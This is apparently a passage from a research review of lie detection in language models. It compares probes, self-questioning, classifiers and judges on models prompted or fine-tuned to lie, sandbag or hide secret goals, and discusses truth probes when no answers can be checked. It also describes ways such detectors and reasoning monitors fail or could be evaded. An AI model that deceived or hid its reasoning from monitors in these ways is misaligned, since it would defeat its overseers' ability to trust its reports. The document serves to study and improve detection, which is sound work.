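- The *unrelated-questions classifier* comes from Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023). After the answer, the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it. For each one they record how much more probable "yes" is than "no", and a logistic regression classifies the 50 numbers. It needs no activations.

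For the last three, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of responses to Alpaca, a set of ordinary user requests.

None of the four compares a truth reading with a stated answer, claim by claim. The two probes test for a sign of lying instead, which makes them easier to apply to a denial such as "I have no information about your gender". To handle the same denial, a truth probe trained on statements about cities would have to classify a claim about the model itself.

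### Prompted lies

To test prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked the questions again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The test had about 5,000 examples and covered 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

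All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
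| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The trend is only approximate. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index of the six, but all three detectors other than the judge did worse on it than on GLM-5.1. The judge also improved partly because some models gave it reasoning to read. Its four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were all on Llama 3.3 and older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning first, so the judge saw only their answers.

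These results are more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating how many lies they would catch. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that some of the role-play prompts may have led a model to adopt the false belief, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

### Trained lies

On the trained model organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The medians were:

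| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, which is what a detector would get if it caught 5 percent of lies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers. But its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it had kept much of its ability to rank lies above honest answers, and that its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. The probe did as well as the Did-You-Lie probe by AUROC. Moving the threshold would help, but researchers would need known lies of the same type to decide where to put it.

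The Apollo probe had a threshold problem before this one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. A 1 percent false positive rate requires one score per response and a threshold that 1 percent of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and used their 99th percentile as the threshold, which gives long responses more weight. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as the original paper described, detection on that paper's role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

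To find out whether training or the type of lie caused the drop on the model organisms, Cooney and colleagues ran the gender test on an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B with the secret in its system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed here too, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop on the model organisms. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, but it covers only one hidden behaviour and one base model.

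The judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The test favoured the judge, which reads the model's reasoning, because the researchers had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed the model's belief. It still scored well below the 0.95 and 0.97 it had reached on prompted lies from the two base models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though one could still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

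### Liars' Bench and Anthropic's tests

Other studies used different kinds of lies and different checks on belief. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers both prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings for both Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method.

But some of its labels may be wrong. One of its tests, Harm Pressure, counts an answer as a lie if the model answers a hazardous science question correctly in a harmless context and incorrectly when the user seems to mean harm. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B examples. The checker disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the supposedly honest answers. If all of those labels should be reversed, a perfect lie detector would have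 a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87) / 2, or about 0.77, against the current labels.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used five settings, each with its own evidence that the model had the correct information.

| Setting | What the model lies about | Evidence that it knows |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | facts, under pressure from an assigned role | it answers correctly without the pressure |
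| Harm Pressure | multiple-choice answers | it answers correctly when nothing suggests harm |
| Password Lock | maths problems | it is right at least 75 percent of the time when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | an encrypted instruction | it follows the instruction that it denies knowing |
| Auditing game | a hidden goal of pleasing the models that score it | unusual prompts get it to reveal the goal |

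The evidence is weakest for the password setting, where the model gives wrong answers by default and might believe them. When Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, it called incorrect solutions wrong 77 percent of the time, which suggests some awareness of the errors. But it also called correct solutions wrong 40 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues allowed no labelled examples from the settings themselves, because none would be available in the cases that matter most. Asking the model in a separate context whether its statements were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honest answers, then including an instruction to be honest when asking, raised the average to 0.88.

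They also tried linear truth probes, the method in these studies that comes closest to directly comparing a model's internal truth representations with its stated answers. The first results on MASK and the auditing game were poor, and they didn't pursue the method. They warn that it might do better with dedicated work, and one of their results supports this. In Claude Haiku 3.5, their best detector for Harm Pressure was a sparse autoencoder feature for "correct multiple-choice answer", which detected the lies perfectly. The feature's use is limited, though, because most lies aren't multiple-choice answers.

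Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. As in MASK, they looked for contradictions between answers to neutral prompts and answers given under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each test, and about 25 percent of the labels changed. For *self-sycophancy*, which concerns whether a model judges a message differently if it seems to be the model's own, 46 percent of labels were unstable. Many of the original "lies" were probably just answers that varied from one attempt to the next.

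Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting without training. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless on sandbagging. However, one that had learned to recognize false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters did work on deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to lack an ability. The researchers think the detectors learned the surface features of each type of lie.

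These detectors work on text, so their failure isn't direct evidence about activation probes. But one proposed explanation for the failure would also apply to probes. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a reason unrelated to the star. It may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it made up a plausible reason without concealing anything, and there was no lie for either method to detect.

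### The Aletheia contest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a contest in which 19 teams competed to build lie detectors. The target models were from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Detectors in one track could only read text and question the model, while those in the other could also use its activations and token probabilities. EleutherAI, a research organisation that led for most of the month, published an account of the contest. The table gives the average AUROC over the three families on the contest's two public datasets, Iris and Notus.

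| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language model judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| The model asked about its own answer | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The averages don't show how much the results differ between models. On Iris, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 for Qwen but only 0.34 for Gemma, where it tended to give honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies. EleutherAI tested five linear probes of its own, and each did significantly worse than guessing on at least one new dataset.

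EleutherAI's text-only method used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as the judge. The judge answered each question without seeing the reply, then broke the reply into claims and decided whether any claim was confidently stated but false, or whether the reply was otherwise misleading. Adding internal signals raised the average AUROC only from 0.926 to 0.945.

This method is largely fact-checking. It works because most lies in the contest were about facts the judge knew, but it can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. EleutherAI also acknowledges that a judge weaker than the model it checks may not be enough as models improve. The teams could test repeatedly on the datasets used for these scores, so the scores may be higher than the results on the hidden final test. On the last day, another team overtook EleutherAI in both tracks.

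### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ most on whether a model can identify its own lies. The average AUROC was 0.82 for Wang and colleagues and about 0.5 in the contest, while Hopkins and colleagues got 0.98 to 0.99 from Qwen3-235B with simple prompting. Differences between models explain part of this. Hopkins and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-27B, which scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt, so the contest's near-chance scores for Gemma 3 aren't surprising. The wording of the question also matters, as models did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role stays in character when addressed directly.

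Self-classification's performance also depends on how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues trained some of their models to lie but not to defend the lies in other contexts, and they note that they put little effort into building a model that would. Self-classification would score much worse on a model that defended its lies in every context.

Probe results differ most sharply on prompted lies. The Apollo probe had a median of 0.85 on them, but Wang and colleagues' truth probes did poorly on MASK, which also consists of prompted lies. Detection improved with capability across the 31 open models, so the greater capability of the Claude models probably doesn't explain the poor results. The two studies also used different training data for their probes, different models, and different kinds of lies, with one set about trivia and the other from role-play. Nobody has changed these one at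 a time, so the cause remains unknown.

Bad labels can explain some of the low scores on Harm Pressure and sycophancy. They explain the drop on Cooney and colleagues' trained models less convincingly, because the Did-You-Lie probe did well when the same gender secret came from a prompt. The detectors themselves seem to have failed on the trained models. The probes had learned from prompted lies, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents its denial. Or it may have left the model denying by habit, with less of the internal signal that accompanies a deliberate lie. If so, labeling the denial a lie would be partly wrong. The model's written reasoning can't show whether this happened, because the model learned to write that reasoning during the same training.

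### Reading the reasoning instead

If a model writes down what it believes and then states the opposite, anyone can compare the two without a probe. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore a serious alternative to reading its internal representations. According to Smith and colleagues, the most sophisticated deception known in current models still relies on written reasoning, because models struggle to carry out a complicated plan without writing it out.

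The advantage depends on the model being candid in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues didn't ask any model to hide its lies from the judge, and the models they trained had learned to state the secret in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found much less benefit in models without such training. Showing the reasoning to their judge raised its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.96 on MASK, from 0.80 to 0.84 on the encrypted instructions and from 0.64 to 0.66 on the password-locked model.

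Future models may also write down less of their deception. Smith and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Models could do more of their reasoning within a single pass through their layers, encode their reasoning so that a monitor can't follow it, or stop reasoning in ordinary language altogether. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

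A probe would be most valuable when there is no sign of the lie in the model's reasoning, but labels taken from the reasoning can't show whether the probe works in those cases. Labels could instead come from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's model with the encrypted instructions follows new instructions in a code that it denies being able to read, which is evidence that it understands them. Cooney and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, since such a model could have learned to turn coded text into the right behaviour without representing what the instruction means.

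## When nobody can check the answers

All of these tests relied on someone who knew the right answer or who had trained the falsehood into the model. The comparison would be most useful where neither is possible. Suppose a model has written a two-million-line program, and its developers want to know whether the claim "this program never sends customers' data to an outside server" is true. The model says it is true. Expert reviewers read as much of the code as they can and agree, and a truth probe gives the claim a high score. But the program does leak data, through an interaction between parts of the code that no reviewer considered together.

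### The validation gap

The probe may have an excellent record on claims with known answers and still be useless here, for the following reasons:

1. Researchers need labels to train and test a probe, and labels exist only for claims that people can judge.
2. On those claims, "true" and "what a competent person would call true" give the same labels. If they differed on some claim, a researcher could find out only from someone better informed, whose opinion would then supply the label.
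3. A probe that reads truth and a probe that reads competent opinion therefore get the same score on every test in that range.
4. Outside the range, the truth and competent opinion can differ, as they do for the leaking program, and no label shows which of them the probe follows.

More test questions don't help decide between the two explanations. A test result favours one explanation only if the result is more likely under that explanation than under the other, and here it is equally likely under both. A researcher who began by thinking the two explanations were equally probable should still think so after a million correct readings.

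This is the problem of the human simulator again, with the probe in place of the reporter. The comparison makes it worse, because the model's answers may follow either rule too. For the leaking program, there are four combinations:

| The probe follows | The answer follows | Divergence? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | no | an honest answer |
| truth | competent opinion | yes | a false answer, detected |
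| competent opinion | truth | yes | a false alarm about an honest answer |
| competent opinion | competent opinion | no | a false answer, missed |

The developers can see only whether the probe and the model's answers diverge, and either result fits both a good case and a bad one. The last row is the most worrying, and it may be fairly likely, because the same kinds of people label the probe's training data and grade the model's answers, so the probe and the model can pick up the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues removed one source of shared mistakes by training a probe without labels, but researchers still need labels to test whether such a probe works.

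None of this shows that existing probes detect opinion rather than truth. They may detect truth on every question, including those nobody can check, and the test results would be the same.

### Burns's case for optimism

Collin Burns, the lead author of the work on Contrast-Consistent Search, argued in 2022 that researchers might find the right feature anyway. He was thinking of a future language model that knows far more than people do, and he assumed that it doesn't actively disguise its internal representations. His argument has four parts:

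1. The model will represent whether claims are true, even when no person knows. If a prompt contains many very hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct as well. To predict it, the model has to represent which answer that is.
2. The model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Whether a claim is true and whether a person would call it true are both useful for predicting text. Whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true is rarely useful, unless the prompt asks.
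3. Researchers can list these features. They search for one that gives consistent and confident verdicts, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they find no more.
4. Researchers can then tell the features apart. On questions that only the model can answer, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50 percent, because people don't know. The model's own verdict should be confident.

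If the third step leaves two candidates, one yes-or-no test is enough to choose between them. Burns expected to need between one and three such tests, and 1,024 candidates would take ten. He also considered a feature that represents what a misaligned AI would say, which would give confident answers to hard questions too. He suggested that a model simulating a liar probably has to keep track of when the liar lies, and that researchers could look for signs of that tracking. He presented this as a rough sketch.

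Burns didn't claim that his results showed models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, or that his method could separate those beliefs from what a human would say. He put the chance that his first claim is true at roughly 75 to 80 percent, and much of that confidence depended on developers being able to adjust the model's prompts or training if necessary. He also guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true". If so, experiments on those models couldn't test the fourth step, because the models lacked the second feature.

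The fourth step works best when people have no opinion, for example about whether a newly invented molecule binds to some protein. It works badly for the leaking program because the reviewers are confident and wrong, so the feature for human opinion would give a strong signal. Researchers could tell from the conflicting signals that there are two features, but not which one to trust.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of features would be short, for reasons beyond the human viewpoints mentioned earlier. A capable model might also represent what a different AI would conclude, or what would follow if it were mistaken on one point, which is a useful way to reason. Such features would give consistent answers, and confident ones on exactly the questions that Burns wants to use. Some might appear only under certain prompts, so a search with one prompt could miss them. Farquhar and colleagues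 estimate a 70 percent chance that label-free consistency methods won't directly help with alignment.

If a model represents truth as a single direction even on subjects that no person understands, reading it off is far simpler than working out what a well-informed person would conclude. A simple probe would probably find that direction, but so would a probe trained on easy labelled questions. Burns's argument therefore depends less on doing without labels than it first seems. It relies on a guess that the model represents truth this simply, and checking that guess directly would require answers that nobody has.

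### Three conditions that existing methods handle badly

Researchers can at least test whether the methods work under conditions that are likely when nobody can check the answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and summarized it in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave each method a set of hard questions without labels, a much easier task with labels, and a Llama 3.1 model with no post-training. They then scored the methods on a separate set of hard questions, using answers they had withheld from the methods.

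The label-free probes used Contrast-Consistent Search or the first principal component. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements of the form "x is larger than y". Garg's wording classifier scored 0.99 on this dataset, which makes it an odd choice for training a truth probe, but adding similar datasets made little difference in early experiments. The researchers also tested prompting methods, which use the model's output probabilities. In *bootstrapped prompting*, for example, the model labels the questions, and its labels become the examples in the next round's prompt.

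In the first condition, the data contain a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth. The model saw a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and each method had to pick the correct one. The researchers then added a line in which the user is unsure but reports a professor's answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar.

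A probe that follows the professor is a small-scale example of the case in the last row of the table above. If the model's answer also follows the professor, the probe and the answer agree, so comparing them gives no warning.

Results were worse on more natural data. One dataset contained political statements, labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the verdicts of nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. Even when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The remedy proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* made no appreciable difference in the professor experiment.

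These failures affect how researchers should read Burns's third step. A search for consistent features may find one that represents political leaning before it finds one that represents truth, and in a subject that nobody understands, people might not recognize which feature they have found.

#### Training sets with almost no bad examples

The second condition is an unbalanced training set. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on, and without labels they can't correct the imbalance. The researchers used sequences of ten commands from an AI agent. In some of them, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, every method that trained on them had an AUROC of 0.75 or less.

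The easy-to-hard probe, which was trained only on the number comparisons and not on the unbalanced set, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where Contrast-Consistent Search reached 0.75 when its training set was balanced. Easy-to-hard generalization may work better in larger models, but the evidence is one comparison between two models.

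The 0.87 should also be read with some caution, because a probe could raise its score somewhat by detecting a difference in style rather than malice. In 58 percent of the safe sequences, at least one command came from a weaker model, while none of the malicious sequences contained such commands. According to Canavan and colleagues, the label-free methods did badly on this data even when it was balanced, partly because of prominent features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were similar in length, so a probe that tracked length would do little better than guessing.

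On mathematics problems, when every solution in the training set was wrong, the "No" version of each pair was always the true one. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations should therefore have removed information about truth as well as about the final word. But the label-free probes did as well as on a balanced set, or better. When every solution was right, they did much worse, as the researchers had expected. It seems hard to predict from a method's design when it will fail.

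#### Questions without answers

The third condition is a question that the model can't answer, either because it doesn't know enough or because the question has no factual answer. A good method should give such questions middling scores. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They then measured *relative confidence*:

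relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is a method's scores on mathematics, and P is its scores on political claims. Suppose the method gives right solutions a score of 2 and wrong ones −2, in equal numbers. Then the average, μ_G, is 0 and the variance, Var(G), is 4.

- If half the political claims score 0.5 and half −0.5, relative confidence is 2 / (2 + 0.125), or 0.94. The method is much less sure about politics, as it should be.
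- If the political claims also score 2 and −2, it is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. The method is equally sure about both.
- If every political claim scores 4, it is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33. The method has separated politics from mathematics.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 percent, including some that had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions. Contrast-Consistent Search failed by largely separating the two datasets, and bootstrapped prompting failed by classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

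The methods here gave confident results on questions that have no answer. This weakens the fourth step of Burns's argument, where he treats confidence on a hard question as a sign that the model knows the answer. His proposal might still work with a better set of candidate features, but researchers would first have to show that confidence in those features depends on whether the model knows the answer.

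#### Failures without warning

Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. One combined the label-free loss with labels from the easy task, and the other took a weighted vote among 128 or 256 probes. For example, voting among principal components avoided political leaning in the political statements but failed on the online comments.

The researchers knew about each of these failures only because they had kept the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn about using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There would be no answers to test against, and a faulty method might look fine until it failed catastrophically. They also warn that passing their tests wouldn't make a method safe, since real questions may be difficult in other ways.

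The tests were easier than real use in two ways. The researchers used labels to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true", and none of the models was trying to interfere with the methods, which would presumably make everything harder. In other respects, the tests may understate what is possible. They didn't include methods that fine-tune the model, or remedies such as using rough labels to rebalance the training set. They also used an unrealistic mixture of school mathematics and political opinion, which probably led some methods to separate the mathematics from the opinions.

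### Harder questions with withheld answers

The simplest way to simulate questions nobody can check is to use harder questions with known answers and withhold those answers until scoring. Mallen and colleagues did this, and later so did Canavan and colleagues. The method tests whether a probe still works on harder questions when the gap in difficulty is known.

Researchers could also gradually increase the difference in difficulty between training and test questions. They might train a probe on questions a child can answer, then test it on school, university and research questions, comparing it at each stage with a probe trained on labels at that level. If the two probes gave similar results at every stage, that would be some reason to expect the same at the next one.

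But the answers to the research questions still come from people. The true labels match the best available human opinion throughout, so a probe that simulates the best-informed expert would pass every stage. It remains untested whether a probe that works on questions some people can answer also works on questions nobody can answer, which is the case that matters.

### Records that people can't guess

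In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers could be scored without relying on anyone's judgement. Five annotators were right 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers' method searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each complete set a score:

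score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The log probabilities come from the model, and α sets their weight. Labels are easy to predict from one another when they all express one concept the model has learned. It is a contradiction to label post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and also label B as more likely than A. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

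With these labels, the model was right 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent when it learned from the true records. A method that had only recovered the annotators' opinions would have stayed near 60 percent. Out of every 100 pairs, the annotators get 40 wrong and the model gets about 20 wrong. Even if all of the model's errors fall among those 40, it is right on the other 20, so it is right on about half or more of the pairs that the annotators got wrong. The validation gap rules out this kind of evidence on ordinary questions. It is available here because human judgement differs from the truth, and comparing the labels with the records shows which one they follow.

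The Llama models' training data isn't public, so Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether it included these blogs, although they give several reasons to think contamination doesn't explain their results overall. The method also produces only labels, so someone would still have to train a probe to read the model's internal representations and test it against the same records. And although these annotators couldn't tell men's writing from women's, the link between writing and the author's gender is an ordinary statistical pattern in human text, and a fact about a two-million-line program may be nothing like that.

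Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task where it had to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. For a new subject without records, researchers wouldn't know whether the model already has the idea they want. Bootstrapped prompting, a related method that takes less compute, produces labels of similar accuracy. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, it settled on "liberal" as the meaning of "correct", so Wen and colleagues' method might do the same.

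### Questions that time will answer

Researchers can also ask a model about a future event, record its internal reading and its stated answer, and check both once the outcome is known. Burns's example of knowledge beyond people's was a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates. Nobody knows next year's news, so no labeller can have passed on an opinion about how a particular event turned out. When experts' forecasts turn out to be wrong, researchers can see whether the internal reading agreed with them.

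Testing a probe's probabilities against later events takes many questions, because one event failing to happen is only weak evidence that its probability was wrong. If a probe correctly gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.7, about 61 to 79 of them will usually happen. Developers may also have replaced the model by the time the results are known.

A forecast also differs from a claim about what a program does now. A model might have information about a leak in code it wrote, but it can't have the same kind of information about the outcome of a future election. Some facts about the present can be checked later; for example, another company might discover the leak within a year. But such cases include only leaks that somebody can discover. A probe could do well on all of them and still fail on leaks that stay hidden, which are the reason for having the probe.

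### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, researchers can check answers with a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. They could take a statement that no mathematician has settled, record the model's internal reading and its stated answer, and then look for a proof or disproof. The program can confirm either one, even if it is too long for any person to follow. The resulting label depends much less on human opinion than most labels do, although a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the researchers intended.

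Similar methods can establish some facts about programs. For a small enough program, a proof could show that it never opens a connection to an outside server, and we could then check the probe's reading of that claim against the proof. A proof may be impractical for a program of two million lines, and "customers' data" is hard to define formally.

We still have to extrapolate from formal claims to all other claims. We already have reason to doubt this extrapolation, because truth probes transfer less well to claims that take more steps to check. The hard statements that get proved are also a biased sample of hard statements, because a person or system was able to settle them.

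### Consistency without answers

Consistency tests work on any subject, including the leaking program. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "the program never sends data out" and 0.4 to "the program sometimes sends data out". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.3, so they would have to change by at least 0.3 in total to be consistent.

A low error of this type establishes very little, because the reviewers' mistaken opinion is consistent too. A good probe can also fail the test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that keeping a large set of probabilities even roughly coherent takes a great deal of computation, so even a model with real knowledge will contradict itself somewhere.

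Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that logical checks matter less than one might expect. When they removed the contradiction penalty, their best results often stayed as good, though the search more often gave every example the same label. They credit most of their success to labels that predict one another. This is a richer kind of consistency, but labels that track what a competent person would call true, rather than what is true, could have it too.

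### Teaching people what the model knows

The remaining approach tries to teach people what the model knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people lack.

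They started with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves. For each one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that satisfied this condition at each step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from the chosen sequence, and z⁻ is the matching activation from a rejected one. The method finds a direction for a concept that nobody had to name first. The direction represents something AlphaZero's plan increases or, with the inequality reversed, something it avoids.

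Most of these directions were familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one, showed it positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it learned to choose those moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also dropped any concept that activations from human games could represent just as well as those from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

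Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
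| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. One concept led AlphaZero to give up its queen for a long-term advantage, which goes against what players normally learn.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a study of four people can hardly support a stronger claim. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters taught with unrelated positions. The researchers did make that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones.

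The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this research to Burns's case for label-free methods. The research supports part of that case by showing that activations can contain useful knowledge that experts lack, and that researchers can extract some of it without human labels. But it doesn't test a method for reading truth from activations, because AlphaZero makes no statements that its activations could contradict. The research also measured success by how well grandmasters' moves agreed with AlphaZero's, and grandmasters who studied a consistently bad player could also get better at predicting its moves. This hardly matters in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. A model that explains why a program is safe has no such record on questions that nobody can check, and people might learn a false idea from it as readily as a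 true one.

Teaching people a new idea is more promising when they can use it to check things for themselves. If the model's activations led reviewers to a kind of data leak they had never considered, they could search the code for it. A leak they found and reproduced would be real regardless of the probe's output. But if they found nothing, they still wouldn't know whether the program was safe or whether it had a leak involving an idea they had failed to learn.

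## Deciding what a result justifies

Developers have to decide what to do with a model's answers before anyone settles these questions. They can act on a flag (any result that marks an answer as a possible lie) or rely on an answer because nothing flagged it. Either choice can be wrong, and how often depends partly on how common lies are, which no detector measures directly.

### How many flags are right

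As an illustration, suppose a batch of 10,000 answers contains 100 lies. A detector catches 73.2 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, which are the rates Cooney and colleagues arrived at for the Apollo probe on role-playing prompts once they had corrected its threshold. It flags about 73 of the lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest answers, so only 42 percent of its flags are right. The share changes a lot with the number of lies:

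| Lies in 10,000 answers | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 732 | 90 | 89% |
| 100 | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 10 | 7 | 100 | 7% |

The same calculation works for a single answer if it is written in odds:

odds of a lie after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if the answer is a lie than if it is honest. Here it is 73.2. With 100 lies in the batch, the odds of a lie start at 1 to 99 and rise to 73.2 to 99, which is equivalent to the 42 percent probability in the table. If an answer isn't flagged, the likelihood ratio is 0.268 / 0.99, or 0.27, so the odds of a lie fall to about a quarter of what they were.

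For 90 percent of flags to be right in the batch with 100 lies, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent without the detector catching fewer lies. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because 10,000 honest answers would produce only about eight false flags.

Balanced accuracy hides the problem because it weights lies and honest answers equally, however rare the lies are. A detector scores 0.91 whether it catches 83 percent of lies with a 1 percent false positive rate or 91 percent with a 9 percent false positive rate. In the batch with 100 lies, 46 percent of flags would be correct at the lower false positive rate and only 9 percent at the higher one.

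### Why the rates may not carry over

The 73.2 percent figure comes from models prompted to deceive. On Cooney and colleagues' models, which were trained to lie, the same probe did about as well as a detector that catches 5 percent of lies. At that rate, it would catch 5 of 100 lies and raise 99 false alarms. Even these models may be too easy a test, because they learned from transcripts of prompted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues note that real lying could emerge at any stage of training, and that each stage might leave different internal representations.

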